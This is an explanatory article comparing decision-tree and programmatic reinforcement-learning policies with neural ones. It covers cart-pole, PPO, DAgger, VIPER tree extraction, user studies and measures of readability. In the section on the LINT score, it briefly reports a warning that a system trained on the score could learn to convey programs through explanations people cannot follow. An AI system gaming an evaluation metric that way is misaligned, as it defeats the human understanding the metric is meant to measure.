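# Decision-tree and programmatic policies compared with neural policies in reinforcement learning

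## What a policy is, and how trees and programs differ from networks

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent, software that may control a robot, a car or a game character, observes its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that maps what it observes to what it does, and training looks for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. In most work since the early 2010s, the policy is a neural network, whose thousands or millions of numbers don't explain to a reader why it chose an action. A smaller line of research writes the policy as a short computer program or as a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. This research aims for policies that people can read and check, and a continuing question is how much performance is lost as a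 result.

### The cart-pole task and its formal description

Cart-pole is an old test problem, simple enough to describe in full. A pole stands on a cart, attached by a joint that swings freely, and the cart slides along a track. Gymnasium's *Cart Pole*, the manual page for a standard software version, lists four observations: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Negative numbers mean left and positive numbers mean right. At each step, the agent pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force and earns one point. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. An older version stops at 200 steps, so a perfect score is 500 in some papers and 200 in others. An agent that pushes at random averages about 20 to 25, according to *Emergent Models* (2026).

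Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A*, transition probabilities *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) of reaching state *s′* after taking action *a* in state *s*, and a reward function *R*. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In cart-pole, the state is the four numbers, the laws of motion determine *P*, and *R* is one point per step. A policy π assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. The return is the total reward in an episode. Many algorithms multiply rewards by a discount factor γ, typically 0.99, for each step of delay, so a point 100 steps away counts for about 0.37.

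Two further quantities recur throughout the field. The value function gives the return that an agent can expect from a state onward if it follows π. The Q-function gives the same expectation for an agent that first takes some action *a*, possibly one π would not choose, and follows π afterwards. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, define them for step *t* of an episode of fixed length by formulas equivalent to

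$$Q_t^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s) + \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}^{\pi}(s')\big]$$

$$V_t^{\pi}(s) = Q_t^{\pi}(s, \pi(s))$$

where 𝔼 stands for the average over the possible next states *s′*, each weighted by its probability *P*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and the value is zero once the episode is over. The difference *V*(*s*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*) is what a single departure from the policy costs. When the pole is upright and still in the middle of the track, the cost is close to nothing, since a good policy recovers from either push. When the pole leans far to the right and is falling, one push to the left can forfeit the rest of the episode.

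### How training produces a neural policy

A deep Q-network estimates the Q-function. The network in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) has one output per action, and the agent chooses the action with the largest output. Training relies on the Bellman equation, under which the best achievable *Q*(*s*, *a*) equals the expected value of the immediate reward plus γ times the largest Q-value in the next state. During training, the agent usually takes this action but sometimes takes a random one, and it stores every step in a memory. The algorithm draws random batches from that memory and adjusts the network's weights to move the output for each action taken toward the reward received plus γ times the network's largest current output for the next state. The batches are random because consecutive steps of a game are too similar to be good training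 data.

Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy itself. The network outputs a probability for each action, and the agent plays a batch of steps. The algorithm estimates each action's advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than the value function predicted, and shifts the weights to make actions with positive advantage more probable. Shifts that are too large can wreck a policy. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, therefore limits them. With *r* for the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and *Â* for its advantage, PPO maximises the average of

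$$\min\big(r\hat{A},\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

With ε set to 0.2, PPO gains nothing from raising a good action's probability by more than 20% in one round. On seven simulated robot tasks, this version had an average normalised score of 0.82, against −0.39 with no limit. PPO is still a reference method. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, takes it as the starting point for training language models.

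The policy network in those robot experiments had two hidden layers of 64 units. For cart-pole, which has four inputs and two outputs, a network of this design has 4,610 adjustable numbers. Each unit in the first layer mixes all four observations, and each unit in the second mixes all 64 results of the first. No weight stands for a condition such as "the pole is leaning left", and changing one weight changes the output a little over a wide range of states. Anyone can compute what the network does in a given state, but it is hard to state in which states it will push left.

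### One task, three policies

Here are a network, a tree and a program for cart-pole.

```
NETWORK   s  = (position, velocity, angle, angular velocity)
          h1 = tanh(W1·s  + b1)      W1: 64 × 4 numbers
          h2 = tanh(W2·h1 + b2)      W2: 64 × 64 numbers
          z  = W3·h2 + b3            W3: 2 × 64 numbers
          push right if z[right] > z[left], otherwise left

TREE      angular velocity > 0 ?
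            yes: push right
            no:  push left

PROGRAM   if angle > -0.02 and angular velocity > -0.30:
              push right
          else:
              push left
```

The tree has the smallest useful shape, with one test and two leaves. Bastani and colleagues found that a tree of this size could score a perfect 200 on a variant of the task in which the cart also had to travel to the right. Shahnazari, Ayyoubzadeh and Keshtparvar (2025) present the program in *BASIL*. They evolved it by random variation and selection in under four seconds, and it scored 500 in their test episodes. Their deep Q-network reached the same score with more than 30,000 parameters.

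Both readable policies push the cart in the direction the pole is falling, which brings the base back under the pole. Neither uses the cart's position or velocity, which *Solving Offline Reinforcement Learning with Decision Tree Regression* (2024) found to matter less for balancing than the pole's angle and angular velocity.

A reader can also find the program's quirks by reading it. Suppose the pole leans 0.01 radians to the left and is falling left at 0.2 radians per second. Both conditions hold, so the program pushes right, which speeds up the fall until one condition no longer holds. Shahnazari and colleagues paraphrase their one-line rule as requiring a positive angular velocity, but the printed threshold of −0.30 also allows some negative velocities. Any reader can catch this error by comparing the paraphrase with the rule.

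Readers can understand such rules only because the inputs have names. The Atari network of Mnih and colleagues took four screen images of 84 by 84 pixels as input, and a rule that tested the brightness of one pixel would explain very little. Researchers who want readable policies for games therefore usually replace the screen images with object-level input, a list of named objects with their positions and velocities.

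### Kinds of tree, and how CART grows one

In an axis-aligned tree, each inner node compares a single observation with a threshold. In an oblique tree, each inner node compares a weighted sum of observations with a threshold, for example "angle + 0.5 × angular velocity > 0". If the boundary between pushing left and pushing right should be a slanted line, one oblique node can represent it, while an axis-aligned tree has to approximate it with a staircase and needs more nodes for each step. The oblique tree therefore needs fewer nodes, but each one is harder to work through by hand. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (2022) uses oblique trees and measures their complexity by depth. *Towards Interpretable-AI Policies Induction using Evolutionary Nonlinear Decision Trees* (2020) also allows curved boundaries, and its trees for simple control tasks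 have about two rules with three terms each.

Most methods grow their trees with CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm from 1984. It needs a table of examples, here states labelled with the right action. CART tries every observed variable and every useful threshold, keeps the split that best separates the actions, and repeats this on each resulting group until each group contains only one action or the tree reaches a size limit. A common measure of how mixed a group is is Gini impurity, one minus the sum of the squared shares of each action. For example, 100 states, half labelled "left" and half "right", have an impurity of 0.5. If a test on the pole's angle yields one group with 40 lefts and 10 rights and another with the reverse, impurity falls to 0.32. A test on the cart's position that leaves both groups evenly mixed keeps impurity at 0.5, so CART chooses the angle.

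CART is greedy, choosing the best split available at each step and never revisiting it. If the right action depends on two observations jointly and neither is informative alone, CART may overlook both. Trees are also discontinuous. A tiny change to a threshold either alters no recorded decision or flips some of them outright, so trees lack the smooth slope that deep Q-networks and PPO follow when adjusting their weights. In *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Vos and Verwer (2024) say this discontinuity is why trees are hard to train on reward.

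### Programs and the languages that bound them

A programmatic policy can be ordinary Python, but much of the research uses a domain-specific language (DSL), a small language made for one kind of problem. Its grammar lists the permitted building blocks and the ways to combine them. A minimal grammar for cart-pole could be:

```
Policy    ::= left | right | if Condition then Policy else Policy
Condition ::= observation > number | Condition and Condition
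```

The evolved program above fits this grammar. The grammar does not allow weighted sums, so a search confined to it cannot find a program that uses one. The choice of DSL therefore determines which behaviours are possible.

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, gave their policy language one operator that retrieves an earlier sensor reading and another that combines the readings over a recent window. Their published cart-pole program pushes left when the sum of recent cart positions exceeds the pole's current angular velocity, and right otherwise. A tree that receives only the current state cannot express this rule. For each task, they narrow the language with a "sketch", a restricted grammar that encodes what an engineer already knows. Their sketch for a simulated racing car permits only if-then choices among PID controllers,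 the standard feedback formulas of control engineering, and the search fills in the conditions and constants.

### Copying a teacher

CART needs examples labelled with the right action, which a trained neural policy can supply but a reward signal cannot. Imitation learning fits a student policy to the recorded decisions of a teacher, which may be a person, a planning program or a network. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form, records each state the teacher encounters with the action it takes, then trains the student to predict the action from the state, as in any classification problem.

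The student's own actions determine which states come next, and the teacher's record may not cover them. A competent cart-pole teacher keeps the pole almost upright, so the record contains hardly any states in which it leans by eight degrees. One wrong push may bring the student to such a state, where it has few or no examples to follow and will probably err again. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that if the student disagrees with the teacher at a rate ε on the teacher's states, and each step costs at most one unit, its extra cost over *T* steps can be as high as *T*²ε. For an episode of 500 steps and one disagreement in a thousand, that is 250 units, or half the maximum possible cost. This is a worst case, but in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of *T*.

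Their remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), collects the teacher's advice where the student needs it:

1. Let the teacher act, record the states and its actions, and fit a first student.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Label each of those states with the action the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add the new examples to all the earlier ones and fit the next student to the whole collection.
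5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and keep the student that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, with a human teacher. With behaviour cloning, more laps of data did not improve the policy, because the laps were nearly alike and none showed how to recover from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track altogether after 15 rounds. In a Super Mario game, the cloned policy often got stuck against obstacles because the teacher always jumped well before reaching them. DAgger's later rounds of data included situations where Mario was stuck.

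DAgger's guarantee replaces *T*²ε with roughly *uT*ε, where ε is now the error on the states that the successive students visit and *u* is the largest loss of reward that one wrong action can cause. If the teacher can recover quickly from any slip, *u* is small. In cart-pole, one wrong push can lose all later reward, so *u* may grow with *T*. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER, their method for extracting trees from networks, to address this weakness. DAgger also requires a teacher that can label any state on request, which is tiring for a person but takes a network very little compute.

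### What people hope for from a readable policy

One hope for tree policies is that we can prove properties of their behavior. An axis-aligned tree with an action at each leaf divides the state space into finitely many boxes and takes the same action throughout each box. Given a model of how the system moves, a solver can check the boxes and prove, for example, that the pole in a balancing task never falls from any permitted starting position. Bastani and colleagues chose trees mainly for this reason.

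Trees can also help people understand a policy. Vos and Verwer describe in words a cart-pole tree with three tests and four leaves. If the pole leans left and is turning left, the policy pushes the cart left, and if the pole leans right and is turning right, it pushes the cart right. A similar sentence covers the remaining cases. Someone who can describe a policy this way might also find a fault and correct it by hand. Measuring a policy's readability is a separate problem.

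The third hope is that trees and programs will generalise to conditions that did not occur in training. Verma and colleagues argue that a well-chosen sketch steers the search toward policies that generalise, and they tested their racing programs on tracks that the search had not used.

Trees and programs may earn lower returns than neural policies. On the 200-step cart-pole task, which counts as solved at a score of 195, the best score Verma and colleagues reported for their programs was 183.15, compared with 197.53 for the neural policy. On the 500-step version, Vos and Verwer's trees, limited to 16 leaves, averaged 493.75, and networks trained with PPO averaged 492.62. When the pole started hanging down and the agent had to swing it up first, the trees averaged 413.62 and the networks 517.10, with wide variation between training runs.

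## Deciding what counts as a readable policy

Anyone who gives up some return for a readable policy should first decide what "readable" has to mean, because that determines which kinds of policy, and therefore which methods, are suitable. In *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023) point out that a neural network is itself a program, written in a language that lets the programmer add layers and units, so calling a policy a program does not establish that it is readable. They also observe that researchers commonly print a few programs and call them interpretable without testing the claim.

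*Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) presents a programmatic policy that chooses among standard scheduling rules. It illustrates the policy's readability with one condition, a weighted sum of five features, but explains only two of them. It leaves studies with people for future work.

### Computing one action or reading the whole policy

Much of the field takes its vocabulary from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). Lipton says a model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and step through every calculation to the output in reasonable time. He notes that this can refer to either the total size of the model or the work needed to compute one output. A decision tree can be enormous and still take little work per output, because a person using it follows only one path from the root to a leaf.

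Cart-pole, with its four observations and two actions, shows how far apart they can be. Compare a full tree of ten levels with a network that has two hidden layers of four units each:

| | Tree with ten levels | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Work to compute one action | 10 comparisons | 40 multiplications, plus additions |
| Length of the whole policy | 1,023 tests and 1,024 leaves | 50 numbers |

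The tree is much easier to use by hand, though it takes much longer to read than the network. Lipton concludes that a deep tree or an unwieldy rule list may be less transparent than a compact network, and that no type of model is interpretable by nature. Trees of this size also appear in real experiments. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, let their extracted trees grow to 1,024 leaves, and found that even a cart-pole tree grows well past what the task needs unless its size is limited.

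A limit on depth helps in both senses, since a tree of depth *d* has at most 2^*d* leaves, or 8 at depth three and 1,024 at depth ten. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its trees so that a person can inspect the whole model. The right limit is partly a matter of taste. Lipton grants that "reasonable time" is subjective, but he thinks human capacity is limited enough to keep the disagreement within a few orders of magnitude.

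A short policy can still be hard to understand. A person can read 50 network weights in a minute without learning when the cart will go left. Such a network lacks what Lipton calls decomposability, which requires each input, parameter and calculation to have its own intuitive explanation.

### What people managed to read

The best-known user study of readable policies had only 15 participants. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2019) gave them three cart-pole policies: a tree, a rule list (if-then rules that the reader checks in order) and a neural network. The tree and the list came from the researchers' method, which trains trees directly on reward. The researchers timed the participants, who worked out each policy's action in five sample states and then rated statements such as "The model's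 logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7.

Participants rated the tree and the rule list well above the network and finished faster with both (*p* < 0.0001 for every difference). The setup also favored the network, because Silva and colleagues had started from one with no hidden layer and reduced its weights to binary values so that people had less arithmetic to do. When participants were shown the real network afterwards, they consistently said they would have abandoned the task.

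But the policies were tiny. The best cart-pole tree had two leaves and the best rule list had two rules, although the full tree printed in the appendix is somewhat larger and contains two redundant tests. The study also reports ratings and times, but not how often participants named the right action. It is good evidence that people find a very small tree quicker and more pleasant to use than a very small network, but it provides little evidence about a tree with 50 leaves.

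*Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues, 2021) compared trees with written descriptions and programs in a study of 231 participants. Trees helped people most in predicting what the agent would do. Participants rated programs as harder to use, and those with little computing experience did better with text. Trees and programs are therefore not equally readable, and the same policy can suit an engineer in one form and a layperson in another. The policies were also small. Crowd workers supplied the example policies on a form with 15 boxes, using a limited list of conditions and actions.

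In *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024), 19 machine-learning practitioners rated four kinds of policy for the video game Pong. They rated the paper's own tree programs highest for showing which inputs matter, how the policy uses them and whether it acts for the right reasons. However, the instructions told them they didn't need to read the policies carefully, so the ratings measure how readable the policies looked.

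In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) asked 50 participants to work out an agent's actions in four states of the Atari game *Ms. Pac-Man* by tracing a tree that imitates a neural policy. The tree's inputs are 16 numbers that a network computes from the screen, labelled only by number, such as "feature 13". In the worked example, feature 13 is above 0.81, feature 7 is below 1.97 and feature 11 is below 20.08, so the agent takes action 7. A reader can follow this path but can't learn from it why Ms. Pac-Man should move that way.

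This tree has two more problems. Qian and colleagues cut it to three levels for display, so a person who has read the short version has not read the full policy that plays the game. The published questions also seem to belong to a different tree, because they give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, while the published tree begins by testing feature 13.

### Measuring readability without readers

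Studies with people are slow and expensive, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that there is no standard protocol for measuring simulatability. It used the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions about a formula's output.

Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, propose a substitute that a computer can measure for each of Lipton's two senses. They use the time the policy takes per action as a substitute for the effort of computing one action, and the policy's size in bytes as a substitute for the effort of reading all of it.

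Raw measurements would be misleading because they depend so much on software. In the 2024 paper, Kohler and colleagues timed trees with 64 tests. The trees took 79 microseconds per action as plain Python programs and 236 as objects in a standard machine-learning library, although a person would have the same decisions to make in either case. The 2025 paper therefore "unfolds" every policy before measuring it, translating it into plain Python that does one operation after another, with no library calls that hide operations.

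Their example is a linear policy for mountain car, a test problem in which a weak engine cannot push a car straight up a hill, so the car has to rock back and forth in a valley to gain speed. In its folded form, the policy is a single call to a stored model, `policy.predict(s)`. Unfolded, and with names in place of the original `s[0]` and `s[1]`, it reads:

```
y0 =  0.969*position - 30.830*velocity + 0.575
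y1 = -0.205*position + 22.592*velocity - 0.630
y2 = -0.763*position +  8.237*velocity + 0.054

max_val = y0
action = 0                  # push left
if y1 > max_val:
    max_val = y1
    action = 1              # do not push
if y2 > max_val:
    action = 2              # push right
```

Computing an action takes six multiplications, six additions or subtractions and two comparisons. Suppose the car is near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, and is moving right at 0.02. The three scores are about −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so the policy pushes right. If the car is moving left at the same speed, the scores are 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so the policy pushes left. In both cases, it pushes in the direction the car is already moving, which is how the car gains speed.

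Describing the policy's behaviour in general takes more work. The policy is very short, but its decision boundary isn't written out, so a reader has to subtract one formula from another to find that "left" outscores "right" when the velocity is below about 0.044 × position + 0.013.

Kohler and colleagues fitted roughly 40,000 policies to neural teachers, including linear policies, trees with single-variable tests, oblique trees and small networks. They tested the two measures, time per action and size in bytes, on classic control tasks such as cart-pole. Before unfolding, policies of the same type received nearly the same values however many parameters they had, which contradicts earlier user studies in which people found some sizes of tree easier to read than others. After unfolding, trees needed less time per action than networks. However, networks could be smaller in bytes than trees with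 a similar number of parameters. Lipton predicted this reversal. Because the ranking can depend on the measure, a claim that one policy is "more interpretable" than another is incomplete unless the measure is specified.

The measures don't fully capture readability. Replacing `s[0]` with `position`, as above, makes the source text longer but the policy easier to read. If the number of times a loop repeats depends on the state, the unfolded program changes length from step to step and has no single size. An operator who checks every decision must repeat the computation until the episode ends, up to 500 times in cart-pole, so time per action may understate the burden. Some researchers use the time needed for formal verification as a third measure, but that describes a solver's work rather than a human reader's.

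### Asking a language model to explain the program

Bashir and colleagues take a different approach, which copes with loops. They reason that if a program is interpretable, a plain-language explanation of it should be enough to rebuild it. Their score, LINT (for "LLM-based interpretability"), works as follows:

1. A language model receives the program and a description of its programming language, and explains the program in everyday words, without going line by line.
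2. Another instance of the model checks the explanation for programming jargon. If it finds any, the system requests a new explanation.
3. A further instance, which never sees the program, tries to write it from the explanation. It makes five attempts.
4. The system compares the behaviour of each attempt with that of the original and keeps the best result.

For a set Π of *n* programs, with *E* for the explaining step, *R* for the rebuilding step and *B* for the similarity of behaviour, the score is

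$$\text{LINT}(\Pi, B) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\pi \in \Pi} B\big(\pi,\ R(E(\pi))\big)$$

They tested it with GPT-4 on policies for MicroRTS, a small real-time strategy game in which units gather resources, build and fight. An automatic search produced twenty of the policies, and the researchers made harder-to-read versions of each by adding 10 or 23 lines of code that do nothing. Without the added lines, the rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals in 94% of states. Agreement fell to 87% with 10 added lines and to 73% with 23. For ten policies written by human programmers, agreement started at 98% and also fell as lines were added.

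In one baseline, a different program picked at random from the same 20 also agreed with the original in 73% of states, because so much of the game is routine resource gathering. So at the heavier level of padding, the explanation gave no measurable information about what made the program distinctive.

The experiment shows that the score drops when programs contain a lot of dead code. It is still unknown whether the score tracks human understanding, since no people took part, and Bashir and colleagues say that user studies should remain the gold standard. They also warn that a language model may know more about strategy games than the intended reader. A stronger model could presumably reconstruct programs that no person would want to untangle, so scores from different models are hard to compare. Bashir and colleagues advise against using the score as a training target, because a system could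 then learn to convey the program through explanations that people cannot follow. Kohler and colleagues object that querying language models is too slow for experiments with thousands of policies.

### What the nodes are about

Many papers measure readability by counting nodes or leaves. Kohler and colleagues object that a person computing one action visits only some of the nodes. The count also depends on whether redundant rules have been removed. In the full lunar-lander rule list of Silva and colleagues, earlier rules make many later ones unreachable, and deleting those would shorten the list without changing any action.

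A more serious objection is that counts ignore what the nodes contain. Ringer and Tokic use the number of leaves as their measure but doubt that it is enough, because people may find a larger tree with clear attributes more readable than a smaller one. A crop-management program from the 2024 paper by Kohler and colleagues supports this. The program reproduces a human expert's fertiliser schedule exactly, and all its inputs have names. But its first test is whether nitrogen minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, which subtracts quantities with different units. The schedule itself is easy to state: apply 27 units after 39 days, 35 after 45 and 54 after 80. The same kind of test works well in Pong, because the difference between two positions is a distance.

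Pixels are the extreme case because no single pixel has a stable meaning. It may show a ball, an enemy or a piece of scenery at different moments. A person could trace a three-test tree over the raw screen images of an Atari game in seconds. Such a tree has simulatability in both of Lipton's senses but fails on decomposability. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their nameless features have the same defect. Their tree for lunar lander is easier to read because the task's inputs are physical quantities. It fires the main engine when the craft is descending fast enough and not rotating anticlockwise by more than a small amount.

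Object-level input avoids this problem. Kohler and colleagues use OCAtari, software that reads the positions of objects directly from the game's memory. It turns a Pong screen into 20 numbers, though Breakout still needs 452. Many of these numbers never change, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong, and removing the constant ones cut the list for the submarine game Seaquest from 172 to 54. The list also limits what the policy can do. If it omits Seaquest's oxygen gauge, no policy can learn to surface when oxygen runs low. Similarly, a Pac-Man policy needs the maze walls, which some object detectors treat as background.

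Outside an emulator, there is usually no memory from which to read object positions. The other object detectors that Kohler and colleagues describe are neural networks that take the image as input, and a robot with a camera would need something similar. A person can then check what the readable policy does with an object's position, but not, in the same way, how the network arrived at it. If the network misses an obstacle, the tree applies its rules to an incomplete list of objects, and nothing in the tree reveals the error.

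### Setting a standard before choosing a method

These results suggest settling four points, in this order:

1. **Who must read the policy?** An engineer may be comfortable with Python and weighted sums. An operator with little computing experience may need a tree with plainly worded tests, or a text alongside it. The inputs must mean something to this reader, and if they come from a network, someone has to test that network separately.
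2. **For what decision?** Approving a controller before use requires knowing what it does across all the states it may meet. Investigating one crash requires only the reason for a few actions. If the decision will rest on a formal proof, perhaps nobody needs to read the policy in full.
3. **In which sense must it be readable?** For the crash investigation, being able to compute single actions is enough, and a tree with a thousand leaves may serve. For approval by inspection, the reader has to get through the whole policy, which rules out most large trees and may favour a short program.
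4. **How large may it be?** The user studies support confidence only for policies with a handful of tests. For anything bigger, run a trial with the intended readers before fixing the limit. Give them the complete policy that will act, not a shortened picture of it, and a set of sample states. Record the time they take and the share of actions they get right. If they must understand the whole policy, also ask them to describe when it takes each action, and check their descriptions against the policy's behaviour. The largest policy that they handle within the time and error rate the decision allows sets the size limit for extraction, training or search.

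## Extracting a tree from a trained network

The most common way to find a tree that acts well within the size limit is extraction, which means training a neural policy with whatever algorithm works best and then fitting a tree to its decisions. Bastani and colleagues justify training the network first by pointing to earlier work on model compression, which suggested that large networks beat simpler models mainly because they are easier to train, not because they can represent more. A good tree may therefore exist even where no algorithm can find it from rewards alone.

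Plain DAgger can extract a tree, but it treats all disagreements with the trained network as equally bad, and a small tree has to disagree somewhere. VIPER changes one step of DAgger so that the tree makes its mistakes where they reduce reward only slightly.

### VIPER step by step

VIPER needs a teacher, the teacher's Q-function, a number of rounds *N* and a number of episodes per round *M*. It then works as follows:

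1. Collect examples as DAgger does: play *M* episodes with the latest tree (in the first round, with the teacher), label the states with the teacher's actions and add them to the earlier examples.
2. Draw a new training set from this collection, choosing each state *s* with a probability proportional to its weight, *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*).
3. Fit a tree to the drawn examples with CART.
4. Repeat for *N* rounds, then test all the trees and keep the best.

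*V* and *Q* are the teacher's value functions, so the weight is the expected return lost by taking the worst action in that state and then following the teacher. For a teacher that always takes the action with the highest Q-value, this is the gap between its highest and lowest Q-values in that state. Only step 2 is new, and it changes the data without modifying CART, so VIPER works with any standard tree library.

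### Why the weight matters

Suppose the collection contains state A 90 times and state B 10 times. In A, the teacher's Q-values are 10 for "left" and 9.9 for "right". In B, they are 0 for "left" and 10 for "right". The tree is limited to one leaf, so it has to take the same action in both states.

| Action at the leaf | Examples it gets right | Total loss |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 90% | 10 × 10 = 100 |
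| Right | 10% | 90 × 0.1 = 9 |

Plain CART counts every example equally, so it chooses "left", the more common action. VIPER gives A a weight of 0.1 and B a weight of 10, so B makes up about 92% of the new training set and CART chooses "right". The resulting tree's action differs from the teacher's nine times out of ten, but it loses less than a tenth as much as the plain CART tree.

With two leaves, CART could separate A from B, and the weights would make no difference. The weights only affect how CART allocates a limited number of leaves, so they matter most for the small trees that people can read.

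The example adds up losses from single decisions as if they together made up the loss in return. Bastani and colleagues prove that they do. Write the loss of a student π at step *t* as

$$\ell_t(s,\pi) = V_t(s) - Q_t(s,\pi(s))$$

where *V* and *Q* again belong to the teacher. Since *Q* is the present reward plus the expected *V* of the next state, the losses in an episode of three steps add up, on average, to

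$$(V_0 - R_0 - V_1) + (V_1 - R_1 - V_2) + (V_2 - R_2) = V_0 - (R_0 + R_1 + R_2)$$

The intermediate values cancel, leaving the teacher's expected return from the starting state minus the rewards the student collected, which is exactly the gap in return. This holds for any number of steps. The identity applies to the states the student visits, not those the teacher visits, so the tree has to play in step 1.

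CART cannot minimise this loss directly, but it can reduce an upper bound on it. The loss is zero where the student agrees with the teacher, and elsewhere it is at most the weight *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*). The gap in return is therefore at most the sum of the weights of the states where the student and teacher disagree. Reducing that sum is an ordinary classification problem with weighted examples.

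Bastani and colleagues call the general algorithm Q-DAgger, and VIPER is its version for trees. Let *J* be the expected cost of a policy, meaning its return with the sign reversed. The guarantees for the best policy found are then

$$\text{DAgger:}\quad J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon + \tilde{O}(1)$$

$$\text{Q-DAgger:}\quad J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T\varepsilon_w + \tilde{O}(1)$$

Here ε is the disagreement rate of the best policy in the student's class on the collected data, and ε_w is the same rate with each disagreement multiplied by its weight. The last term stays roughly constant as episodes get longer. DAgger's bound multiplies every disagreement by *u*, the most reward that a wrong action can lose in any state.

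Suppose an episode lasts 500 steps and one action can lose the entire return of 500, so *u* is 500. If a tree disagrees with its teacher 1% of the time, DAgger's bound allows a loss of return of 500 × 500 × 0.01 = 2,500, five times the return available. Q-DAgger's bound allows a loss of 500 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.5 if all the disagreements occur in states with a weight of 0.1. The two bounds are equal if all the disagreements occur in states where one action can lose the entire return.

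### Tree sizes in Pong

Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on the Atari game Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21. The teacher was a deep Q-network that plays perfectly from screen images. The tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. A teacher and student can have different inputs in this way because the teacher only has to label the states. VIPER ran for 80 rounds of 10 episodes each. The smallest trees that reached a given score had these numbers of nodes:

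| Score | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

VIPER reaches a perfect score with a tree about a tenth the size of the one DAgger needs, but that tree still has 384 tests, far more than people have handled in any user study. A solver can process a tree of this size. For someone who wants to read the policy, the 63-test tree is a better choice, though it is still long and scores one point lower.

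### Where the theory stops

Q-DAgger's guarantee does not extend to VIPER. The proof requires a no-regret learner, one whose average loss over the rounds approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight. Ross and colleagues get this property from strongly convex losses, which are roughly bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. VIPER fits its trees with CART, which is greedy, and a tree's error is not convex. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge this and call their use of CART a heuristic.

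The required number of rounds is also impractically large. It grows with the square of the episode length times the square of the largest weight. For 500-step cart-pole, where one mistake can lose nearly 500 points, that is about 60 billion rounds before constant factors, compared with the 80 used for Pong. The support for VIPER therefore comes from experiments, and the theory mainly explains why weighting is sensible.

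Another weakness is that VIPER weights each state by the loss from its worst action, even when the tree makes a smaller mistake. If the actions in a state have Q-values of 10, 9.9 and 0, a tree that takes the second action loses 0.1, but VIPER weights the mistake as if it lost 10. This cannot happen with only two actions, as in cart-pole, because the only wrong action is also the worst one.

Bastani and colleagues support their loss with an example that shows how much this can matter. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor of, say, 19 squares. One square before the left end, the action "down" leads to a prize of 30, and at the right end there is a prize of 29.5. The student must be either "always left" or "always right". "Always left" copies the teacher in nine of its ten moves but walks past the better prize and earns nothing, while "always right" copies the teacher in one move out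 of ten and earns 29.5. The exact loss correctly favours "always right", even though "always left" has the higher plain accuracy.

However, VIPER's weights would not help here. An unavailable action, such as "down" in the other squares, ends the episode with no reward. The worst action therefore lowers the return by 30 in every square where the student could go wrong, so all the weights are equal and "always left" also scores better on weighted accuracy.

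A teacher trained with a policy-gradient method such as PPO usually has no Q-function, so Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the teacher assigns to each action. A state where the teacher chooses "left" with 99% probability and "right" with 1% then gets a weight of about 4.6, and a state where the two are equally likely gets a weight of 0. The substitution comes from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which an action's probability rises exponentially with its Q-value. Outside that setting, a network can assign nearly all the probability to one action even when both actions would work equally well. The state then gets a large weight even though the choice of action there has little effect on the return.

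*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) uses another substitute weight when the teacher is a PPO network, the margin between the two highest logits, which are the network's raw scores before it converts them to probabilities. With two actions, this margin equals the log-probability gap. With more, it compares the best action with the second best and ignores the worst, so it can give a low weight to a state with two good actions and a fatal one. Results that papers report as VIPER can therefore come from different weights, and comparing them requires checking which weight each paper used.

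### Slanted boundaries and continuous actions

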